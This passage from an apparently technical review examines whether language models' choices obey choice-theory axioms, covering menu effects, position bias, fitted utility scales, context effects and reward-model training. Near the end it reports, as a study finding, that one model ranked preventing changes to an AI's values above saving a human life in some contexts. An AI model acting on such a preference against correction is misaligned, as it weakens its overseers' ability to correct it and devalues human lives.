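| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 1.6 | 1.000 | 0.269 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 2.1 | 0.957 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 2.4 | 1.000 | 0.008 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 3.0 | 0.857 | 0.072 |
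| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 5.1 | 0.986 | 0.797 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 5.2 | 0.983 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 15.4 | 0.968 | 0.000 |

None of the models keeps its odds constant, and for six of the twelve they change by a factor of about three or more. Yet all twelve score 1.000 for monotonicity, which means they always give a higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk. Transitivity is also high, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku. However, the transitivity index measures only whether a model that favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C, not by how much, so a model could score 1.000 and still violate the product rule for every set of three portfolios.

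A threefold fall in the odds can lower an option's probability of being chosen from 95% to 86%, which leaves it the clear favourite, or from 60% to 33%, which reverses the choice. The order of the models' preferences is therefore more stable than the strength of those preferences, and it changes mainly when two portfolios are almost equally attractive.

The estimates for the Claude and GPT models in the table have sampling error because they come from about 50 answers per menu of three. If these answers split evenly between A and B, the log-odds have a standard error of about 0.28. Errors of this size lower the index even if the true odds are constant. The open-weight models have no sampling error, and their indices cover the whole range from 0.122 to 0.920.

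The index also depends on how strongly a model's logits respond to anything. A model that always gave every option the same probability would score a perfect 1. Buchanan and Foster estimated how far each model's log-odds move for one unit of utility, which is worth roughly one percentage point of expected return. They move by 1.48 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for the smaller Llama. The useless option changes Gemma 4's odds fifteenfold, which is equivalent to about two points of return, and the smaller Llama's odds 1.2-fold, which is equivalent to about four. By this measure, the option affects the smaller Llama, which has the best index, more than Gemma 4, which has the worst. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned three copies of the smaller Llama towards the same attitude to risk but with logit gaps in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and the copies had indices of 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496.

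Training can make the odds more stable. The same model, fine-tuned towards two different levels of risk aversion, scored 0.587 and 0.355. When the training also penalised changes in the odds after a dominated option was added to the menu, the scores were 0.800 and 0.948. Writing the menu into a prompt therefore does not make the violations unavoidable.

### Labels for short texts

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev does not generate text, so the results apply only indirectly to chatbots. The design is more thorough than the portfolio study's. The researchers registered their hypotheses and fixed the test items and analysis code before the first measurement. They made 299,463 calls to the model, and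 the main run cost under seven dollars.

The task was to label bank customers' messages, requests to a digital assistant and news stories. For each text, option A was the correct label and option B was the wrong label that had received the most probability in a preliminary run. The researchers added a third label, which was either a label from another subject, a random label from the same set, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They measured the shift in the log-odds of A over B on the 647 of 2,500 texts for which both labels had non-negligible probability. Identical calls to Jev can return different probabilities, so they repeated the calls for every set of options and subtracted the variation between repeats.

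Every kind of added label moved the odds. In the two main datasets, customer messages and assistant requests, the typical shift was 0.20 to 0.52 nats (units of natural log-odds), which changes the odds by 22% to 68%. Even labels from another subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. Few of these shifts changed Jev's first choice. Among all the bank messages, a paraphrase changed it in 15% of cases, other added labels in 5 to 6%, and simple repetition in 1%.

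Some of the shifts are in the direction Debreu's example suggests. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds towards the correct one by about 0.10 nats, because the new label took probability mainly from the one it resembled. The attraction effect would have moved the odds the other way. But adding a label similar to the correct answer had no detectable effect, so similarity explains only part of the pattern.

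The paraphrase directly tests Luce's rule against Tversky's elimination by aspects. The table gives average probabilities in per cent. Both predictions assume the paraphrase is exactly as good as the original wording.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6 | 34.4 | – |
| After, by Luce's rule | 49 | 26 | 26 |
| After, by elimination by aspects | 65.6 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
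| After, observed | 64.0 | 23.6 | 12.4 |

The correct label keeps nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase gets only a third of the two wrong wordings' combined probability, rather than the predicted half. Under Luce's rule, the odds of the correct label over the original wrong one should stay the same however strong the paraphrase is. They rose by a factor of about 1.44, whereas elimination by aspects predicts a factor of 2. Rajput and colleagues suggest nested logit for such intermediate cases. With both wrong wordings in one nest, a λ of about 0.17 reproduces the average shares, so the two are very close substitutes for Jev.

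The shifts grow with menu length. When the menu was padded with labels from unrelated subjects, the typical shift rose from 0.26 nats on a menu of four to 0.68 on a menu of 32 and 1.02 on a menu of 255. A shift of one nat can turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%. Padding from the same subject had a smaller effect, reaching 0.80 nats on the longest menu. A threshold such as "act if the probability exceeds 70%" can therefore fail when someone adds labels to the menu, even if the new labels are almost never right.

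Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removes the problem almost entirely, with shifts below 0.02 nats. But choosing the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than offering all the labels together. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% instead of 85%. Comparing labels seems to provide useful information. For example, a broad label may fit a message well enough until the reader sees a more specific one.

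In an exploratory comparison, the researchers also ran two small open models on the same texts. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and then rescales the scores, stayed close to Luce's rule, with shifts of 0.01 to 0.03 nats, but its accuracy fell fastest as the number of options grew. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the only ordinary language model in the study, read all the options in its prompt and was the furthest from constant odds, with shifts of 0.70 to 1.10 nats, at least about twice those of Jev.

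Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, an open model of the same general kind as Jev. They kept the correct label and one wrong label fixed and added others one at a time. Each doubling of the menu moved the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.24 to 2.07 nats, depending on the dataset and the version of the model. The largest shifts occurred in a fine-tuned version, but they hardly affect its choices because its logit gaps were already 17 nats or more on menus of two. Jev also violates the axiom, but in the opposite direction, since long lists of unrelated labels moved its odds against the correct answer.

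Khan and colleagues also tested how well choices from pairs predict choices from longer menus. They predicted that Laya would label a text correctly if the right label beat each rival in a pairwise choice. On menus of 12 and 24 labels, the accuracy predicted this way was within 4.7 percentage points of Laya's actual accuracy. Probabilities computed from the pairs were much less accurate, missing the probability Laya gave the correct label by 9 to 23 points on average. Strengths fitted to Laya's pairwise choices would therefore predict its accuracy on a long menu reasonably well, but not its confidence. Another language model generated the texts and their labels, so the texts may have been easier to label or more uniform than real messages.

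### Position bias as a rival explanation

Position bias is a chooser's tendency to favour an option because of its place or label in the list. It can look like a violation of IIA. Suppose A and B are equally good, but a model doubles the strength of whichever option comes last. When the list is A then B, the odds of A over B are 1 to 2. Adding a very poor option C to the end removes B's advantage and makes the odds even, although the content of C had no influence.

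Presenting every menu in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes the false violation. With B listed first, the odds of A over B are 2 to 1 without C and 1 to 1 with C. Averaging over both orders then gives log-odds of zero on both menus. This works only if a position gives the same advantage to whichever option occupies it. Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds would not remove the effect completely. If A were three times as good as B, the average probability of A would be 72.9% without C, whereas with C last the odds of A over B would be the true 3 to 1, or 75%.

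Buchanan and Foster presented every pair of portfolios in both orders and took half the difference between the two log-odds gaps, which has the same effect. They applied a similar correction to the menus of three but did not explain it in full. The correction matters a great deal for their models. When A and B were the same portfolio, seven of the twelve models chose the same letter nearly every time, scoring below 0.02 on an index where 1 means equal probabilities (last column of the table above). All the open-weight models except Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

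The table as a whole gives little support for their conclusion that position bias and violations of IIA go together. They base it on Gemma 4 and the larger Qwen model, which score badly on both, but the correlation between the two indices across all twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has an extreme position bias but one of the best IIA indices, while Gemma 2 treats identical portfolios almost equally but has one of the worst.

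A strong position bias between identical options also need not affect important decisions. In a separate test on the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was clearly better. The models chose the same position in both orders in 14% of pairs when higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. When Buchanan and Foster had four models reason in writing before answering, the position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one.

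The position that models favour differs between tasks. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) offered six models menus of three products and found that they chose the first product less often, by 16 to 37 percentage points, although the effect was not statistically significant for one model. A fixed correction that assumes models prefer the first option would have made these results worse.

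Position bias is unlikely to explain the shift in the Jev study. Rajput and colleagues used both orders of A and B in every comparison and placed the added label in every position. Averaged over all texts, being listed first changed an option's probability by less than one percentage point. The added label's position did affect the size of the shift. A paraphrase of the wrong answer moved the odds by 0.57 nats when it came first and 0.36 when it came last. The main results use the last position, so they understate the shift a user would see with options in an arbitrary order. Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37" and moving their text into a description did not reduce the shift.

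Averaging over orders can therefore correct the comparison between menus, but it requires running the model once for each order and does little to improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues placed the correct label at random. In an unplanned analysis, they found that for two of three sets of labels, Laya was 6 to 8 percentage points less accurate when the correct label came last than when it came first. Averaging the probabilities over up to ten orders improved accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and none of the gains was clearly different from zero.

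Adding an option also changes the wording of the prompt, and wording can affect choices even when the menu stays the same. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave twelve models a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product, in both orders, and varied only the sentence before the choice. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when that sentence suggested a treat or an upgrade rather than a routine purchase. This does not violate Luce's axiom, which does not restrict how choices vary with a chooser's circumstances, and the models may reasonably have treated the sentence as information about what the buyer wanted. But it shows that the odds between two unchanged options depend on the rest of the prompt as well as the menu.

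An experimenter could separate the two influences by adding text of similar length that is not an option. The portfolio study has no such control, and the Jev study has only a partial one, in which Rajput and colleagues added up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call. These changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.06 percentage points, so Jev's shifts come from the list of options and not from the amount of other material in the call. An ordinary language model reads everything in one prompt, so unrelated questions might affect its answers more.

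## Fitting one scale of preference to a language model's pairwise choices

Researchers usually study a language model's preferences by offering it two options at a time. This avoids the menu effects described in the previous section, but they still have to assume that a single score for each option can account for the model's choices across all the separate prompts.

The procedure starts with a list of outcomes or tasks. The researcher puts two of them in a prompt, tells the model to answer only A or B, and repeats the question with the options swapped to offset position bias. The researcher runs each version several times because sampling makes the answers vary. If the model picks the same outcome in 17 of 20 answers, that outcome's win rate on the pair is 85%. The researcher then fits scores to the win rates of most pairs and checks whether those scores predict the model's choices on the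 remaining pairs.

Without held-out pairs this would be a weak test, because some difference in scores can fit any single win rate between 0 and 100%. Fifty outcomes form 1,225 pairs, but their scores have only 49 independent differences, so the scores can't be adjusted to fit each pair separately. If a language model always gave the same answer to a given pair but chose that answer arbitrarily, the fitted scores would correctly predict only about half of the held-out choices.

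### Utility engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they compared only some of the pairs. They started with a random selection, then added pairs of outcomes with close fitted scores and few comparisons so far.

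They fitted a Thurstonian model that gives each outcome its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

For 500 outcomes, this model has 998 free parameters, compared with 499 in the Bradley–Terry model. Because each outcome has its own standard deviation, the model can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as in the earlier example of the restaurant with the erratic cook, but it cannot produce cycles in majority choices.

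The scores predicted held-out choices more accurately for more capable models, meaning those that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. These models also had firmer preferences. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% if choices were random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They call the study and control of these systems utility engineering, after utility, the economist's term for a number that is higher for outcomes the chooser prefers.

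The accuracy measure tests the order of the outcomes more than the distances between them. A prediction counts as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted score, so a predicted win rate of 51% is correct even if the observed rate is 99%. Accuracy also depends on how many of the held-out pairs are close, because pairs that are far apart are easier to predict. For example, any chooser with ordinary values would rank the kayak above the asteroid.

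The study's exchange rates depend on the distances between outcomes on the scale. For outcomes that come in quantities, such as N lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b and calculated how many units of one good equal one unit of another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

These rates are very sensitive to the slope a. Suppose the model picks one life in country X over one life in country Y 79% of the time. If every σ is 1, the means differ by 1.15. With a slope of 0.5 for both countries, one life in X is worth exp(1.15/0.5), or about 10 lives in Y. With a slope of 0.25, the same preference makes it worth about 100. If a model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, the fitted rates will therefore make it seem to value lives in different countries very unequally.

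Mazeika and colleagues tested one consequence of treating the scores as amounts. If an agent maximises expected utility, its score for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, equals the probability-weighted average of its scores for the prizes. The gap between the lottery's score and this average was smaller in more capable models. This supports using the distances between scores, at least for the outcomes in those lotteries.

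### Task preferences in system cards

Anthropic uses pairwise choices for a different purpose, as part of examining whether its models might have welfare that matters morally. Recent system cards, the documents about testing that it publishes when it releases models, have a chapter on this question. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that chapter includes a section on task preferences. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the section, Anthropic compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. For every model tested, separate ratings of a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of preference. Mythos Preview's preferences had the strongest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that call for autonomous work.

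A correlation of this kind requires one number per task, which could be a fitted score or the task's average win rate. The two can differ if some tasks are paired with stronger alternatives than others, which is hard to avoid when 3,600 tasks form about 6.5 million pairs. But an average win rate can be calculated even when the choices contain cycles, so a finding that a model tends to choose difficult tasks requires much weaker assumptions than an exchange rate between lives.

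Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, appeared in September. It again covers task preferences and trade-offs between helping users and measures for the model's own welfare. Mythos 5.1 chose the welfare measures less often than most earlier models did. Among those measures, it most often prioritized information, such as being told about its harmful mistakes. A card for version 5.2 followed in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its welfare assessment contained few surprises.

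In interviews, the concern Mythos 5.1 expressed most often was that its reports about itself might be invalid, because training could have taught it to answer positively. The same doubt applies when a model says it prefers helpful and harmless tasks, because developers train models to express that preference.

### One ordering or several

Calling a fitted scale the model's utility function means assuming that a single ordering underlies the choices, that this ordering stays the same when the surrounding task changes, and that it affects what the model does outside the choice test.

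Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the assumption of a single ordering on seven open-weight models. They used four tasks with 50 items each. In each task, the models chose between two items: the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the US city with more inhabitants, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They gave every model all 1,225 pairs for each task, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

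Chawla and colleagues based their test on strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by average win rate and, for every three items, measured how far the first item's win rate over the third fell short of the larger of the other two win rates. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. Sampling error produces some shortfalls even when a single ordering is correct. To estimate their size, Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in which a pair's win rate depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates.

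The observed shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. This held when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts does not explain the difference. The average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations and by about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. Most of these differences were between 1 and 8 points. The simulation is approximate, because a gap in average win rates is a good substitute for a gap in scores only when the scores are fairly close.

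Random utility models are guaranteed to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, although Chawla and colleagues write that all of them satisfy it. Mazeika and colleagues allowed unequal variances, so the large shortfalls are not evidence against their model.

Cycles of preference would be evidence against the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Their model cannot produce this pattern. However, one example out of 19,600 possible sets of three is weak evidence, because a few pairs with win rates near 50% can form a cycle by chance. Mazeika and colleagues found cycle rates below 1% in the largest models, which suggests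 that cycles are rare when the outcomes differ greatly.

### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several orderings, each internally consistent. Suppose a chooser follows the ordering A, B, C on 60% of occasions and C, A, B on the other 40%. A then beats B every time, but A and B each beat C only 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C every time. A mixture of three suitable orderings can also produce cycles, as majority votes among people can.

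Their mixture Bradley–Terry model gives each ordering k its own strengths v and a weight π. It also adds a probability α that the model answers at random, because language models sometimes decline to choose and say that they are picking arbitrarily:

P(i beats j) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × v(i, k) / (v(i, k) + v(j, k))].

The sum runs over at most five orderings. The table shows the effective number of orderings for each fit, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Asterisks mark fits in which the estimation did not converge well.

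| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, the researchers repeatedly held out a fifth of the pairs and predicted their win rates. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale, with or without random answers. The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

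For jokes and city populations, using more than one ordering improved predictions little or not at all, although the table shows an effective number of orderings above 1 for most models. So an effective number above 1 does not guarantee better predictions. The highest numbers are also the least certain, because in tests on artificial data the method reliably recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five.

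The mixture does not explain all the violations either, because some occur where there is only one ordering. One ordering was enough for OLMo 3 on half-lives, yet its excess shortfall on that task was 7.7 points, among the largest in the study. One was also enough for Gemma 4 on the moral dilemmas, where its excess shortfall was 3.3 points.

Similarity between options is one possible explanation for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Savage's example of the trips to Paris and Rome violates this condition, but explaining it doesn't require several orderings of the trips. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a mixture of orderings from correlated noise.

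Each answer comes from a separate run of the model and compares only two items, so no run can show whether the model applies one ordering consistently to several pairs. The orderings are inferred from the table of win rates. Asking for many comparisons in one conversation would test this consistency more directly, although earlier answers might influence later ones.

The factual tasks show that several orderings need not mean several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third, while the ordering with the most weight ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They interpret the orderings on the moral dilemmas as different ethical outlooks, but confusion could produce the same statistical pattern there.

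A single scale can hide differences between models. If a model's choices come from a mixture of orderings, the scale shows only their average ranking. Two such models may have similar average rankings even though some of their separate orderings disagree. A user of such a model sees only one sampled answer, and the average ranking may match none of the orderings that could have produced it.

### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

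Developers often use a language model to judge which of two other models' replies is better, which is also a pairwise choice. Yi Xu and three co-authors showed in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that these judgments can be non-transitive. When they are, the resulting ranking depends on which system is used as the baseline that all the others are compared with.

For example, suppose a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each two times in three. With Z as the baseline, Y wins 67% of its comparisons and X only 33%, so Y ranks above X, even though the judge prefers X when it compares the two directly. A star design, which compares every system only with the baseline, cannot reveal this cycle. Comparing all pairs would reveal it, and fitting one score per system to the results would at least make the ranking independent of any single baseline. Here, all three systems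 would get the same score.

### The same outcomes in different contexts

A scale that fits a model's choices well under one kind of prompt can change under another. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various US politicians, its scores as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its scores as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its scores as Donald Trump. A model that follows instructions should change its answers in this way, so a fitted scale describes a model together with its prompt.

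*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) examined a less obvious change, giving the model a task but no role to play. The researchers put each choice in the context of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the answers with those to the bare question. The models could use up to 768 tokens to reason before choosing. The 50 outcomes came from six domains, such as human lives, money, animals and the model's own continuation. The researchers asked about every pair 20 times in each context, including the bare question, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. They then fitted a separate Thurstonian scale to each context.

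The overall order hardly changed. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, but a high correlation is expected when the outcomes differ as much as nuclear war and a gift of one dollar. Within domains, however, many ranks changed. The table shows how often an outcome's rank differed significantly between two contexts and the share of outcomes for which this happened at least once. The last column shows how much exchange rates varied, measured as the ratio of the largest to the smallest rate across the five contexts for the median pair of outcomes.

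| Model | Significant differences in rank | Outcomes affected | Range of exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 60% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 60% | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 70% | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 70% | 3.68 |

On average, the exchange rate for the median pair varied by a factor of 2.47. The exchange rate here is the ratio of two scores, with "no change" set to zero, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated theirs from their curves. The factor probably overstates the effect of context, because sampling error alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Comparing the contexts two at a time gives a typical factor of 1.55. Ratios also become unstable when the score in the denominator is close to zero, which may explain why some pairs varied more than a hundredfold.

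The changes in rank were largest for animals and human lives and smallest for world events. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that context matters most where no objective standard settles the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smaller Llama was the least. More capable models were therefore not more stable across contexts, even though they are more coherent within one. Part of this difference may be because firmer preferences make any shift easier to detect.

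A second experiment compared the effect of context with that of ordinary variation in prompts. The models chose between 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, the choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between contexts, but in only 10% between paraphrases and 5% between temperatures, which is about what chance alone would produce. All five models also favoured the countries of the Global North more when asked the bare question than they did on average across contexts, so the bare question was not a neutral midpoint.

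According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos Preview that its own tests found a similar effect, with pairwise preferences shifting substantially depending on who asks and how, though only in a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

A model's choices may change when it writes a Reddit post because its preferences change, or because it chooses the option it expects the user to want in such a post. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations, so these results don't show that the preferences themselves change. The distinction matters little for predicting a model's choices during real work, because a scale fitted to bare questions can be wrong in either case.

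### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people often do. They first fitted a Thurstonian scale for each model in four domains: policies, and lives saved, grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. The scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

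Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text was judged the best. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own scale, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each had been written for. The researchers ran 8,400 comparisons.

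They also checked that the models could write better or worse in response to a prompt, and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first-named version, excluding ties, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column counts the combinations of model and task in which that version was significantly better.

| Comparison | Preferred | Significant cases |
|---|---|---|
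| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to do its best against not doing so | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 25 of 28 |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | – |

The models did not write better texts for outcomes that they had ranked highly. The confidence interval includes an advantage of three or four percentage points, but excludes one close to the effect of a direct appeal for effort. The models' limited ability cannot explain the result, because the appeal produced longer and better texts on the same tasks.

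Other explanations remain possible. A model may not treat a sponsor's promise in a prompt as real. The two outcomes also came from the same domain. In three of the four domains both outcomes saved lives, so a model might work equally hard for either. Harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the texts, but Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop may not reflect the preferences measured by the fitted scale.

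The scales predict some behaviour outside the A-or-B format. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted score more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A fitted scale therefore seems to predict what a model will choose or recommend better than how well it will perform a task.

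Training can change a model's pairwise choices separately from its answers to open questions. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. After training, the model named its own highest-scoring option in 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%.

### The case for a single scale as a summary

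Mazeika and colleagues regard the remaining inconsistencies as noise around a scale that describes most choices well. Later studies partly support this view. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, a single scale correctly predicted about 19 out of 20 held-out choices, and the broad order of outcomes stayed the same in every context that Trhlik and colleagues tried. One number per outcome is also far easier to inspect than thousands of win rates.

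Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the scale was an artefact of their prompts. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the instructions, changed the labels and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes, so superficial features of the prompt do not determine them. The tests did not cover relevant context, such as a news article that gives the model a reason to choose differently, because the code had nothing to do with the choices.

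Mazeika and colleagues' defence against position bias is more debatable. Even large models sometimes give the same letter, A or B, whichever order the options are in. They argue that a model does this when it is indifferent but has to choose, and that averaging over both orders correctly turns these answers into a win rate of 50%. As evidence, they show that scores fitted to the averaged answers predict held-out choices much better.

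Averaging the choice rates from the two orders can also hide a weak preference. Suppose a model's preference for x over y adds 0.5 to the log-odds of picking x, and listing an option first adds 3 to the log-odds of picking that option. The model then picks x 97% of the time when x comes first and 8% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference, although the model would pick x 62% of the time without the position bias. Averaging the log-odds recovers the 62%, but this requires the model's probabilities or many more than ten answers per prompt. Averaging should improve predictions under either explanation.

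Networks' internal activations also provide evidence for the scale. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that take these activations as input, to predict an outcome's mean and standard deviation from its description alone. In larger models, the predicted values accounted for the choices almost as well as freely fitted scores. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with internal representations of emotion, according to *Section 5* of the same online summary of its card. A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it to choose.

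How much these arguments establish depends on how the scale is used. It can show that a model places nuclear war far below losing money or tends to choose difficult tasks. It is much less reliable for close comparisons on sensitive subjects. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none when writing a news article or answering the bare question.

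## Reward models and direct preference optimization

Developers also fit the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices between a language model's replies, then use the fitted scores to train the language model. A poor fit therefore affects what the language model learns to write.

### From video clips to chatbot replies

The method began with video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs for tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily define, such as a backflip. They showed people two clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network gave each moment of a clip a reward, and these added up to a total R for the clip. Their model of the human choice was

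P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

Christiano and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards, adjusting it to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. They took the formula for the choice probabilities from Bradley and Terry, described it as a special case of Luce's rule, and compared the rewards to Elo ratings. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a program to earn high predicted rewards. About an hour of human comparisons was enough to teach the program a backflip.

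Raters sometimes make mistakes even when the difference between two clips is obvious, so Christiano et al. (2017) adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap in reward. This limits the influence of a single mistake. If a rater picks the clip whose total reward is lower by 10, the negative log-probability of that answer is about 10 under the plain formula but only about 3 under the adjusted one.

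Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same approach to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Their reward model gives one number r(x, y) to a whole reply y to a prompt x. If the rater preferred reply w to reply l, the loss for that comparison is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

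where σ is the logistic function, which machine learning researchers usually call the sigmoid. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred reply leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Minimising the average loss is the maximum likelihood method described earlier, with a network's output in place of a separate score for each option.

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs, and each reply appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted during its first pass through the data. They prevented this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step. Raters preferred the replies of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original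 GPT-3, with 175 billion.

Disagreement among raters limited the reward models' accuracy. Two raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. At that rate of agreement, a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual rater's choice between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread over the pairs. The reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of other raters' choices.

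### What the comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model has an undetermined additive constant for every prompt, rather than the single one in players' scores fitted to chess results. Raters compare replies only with other replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every reply to one prompt changes no predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition.

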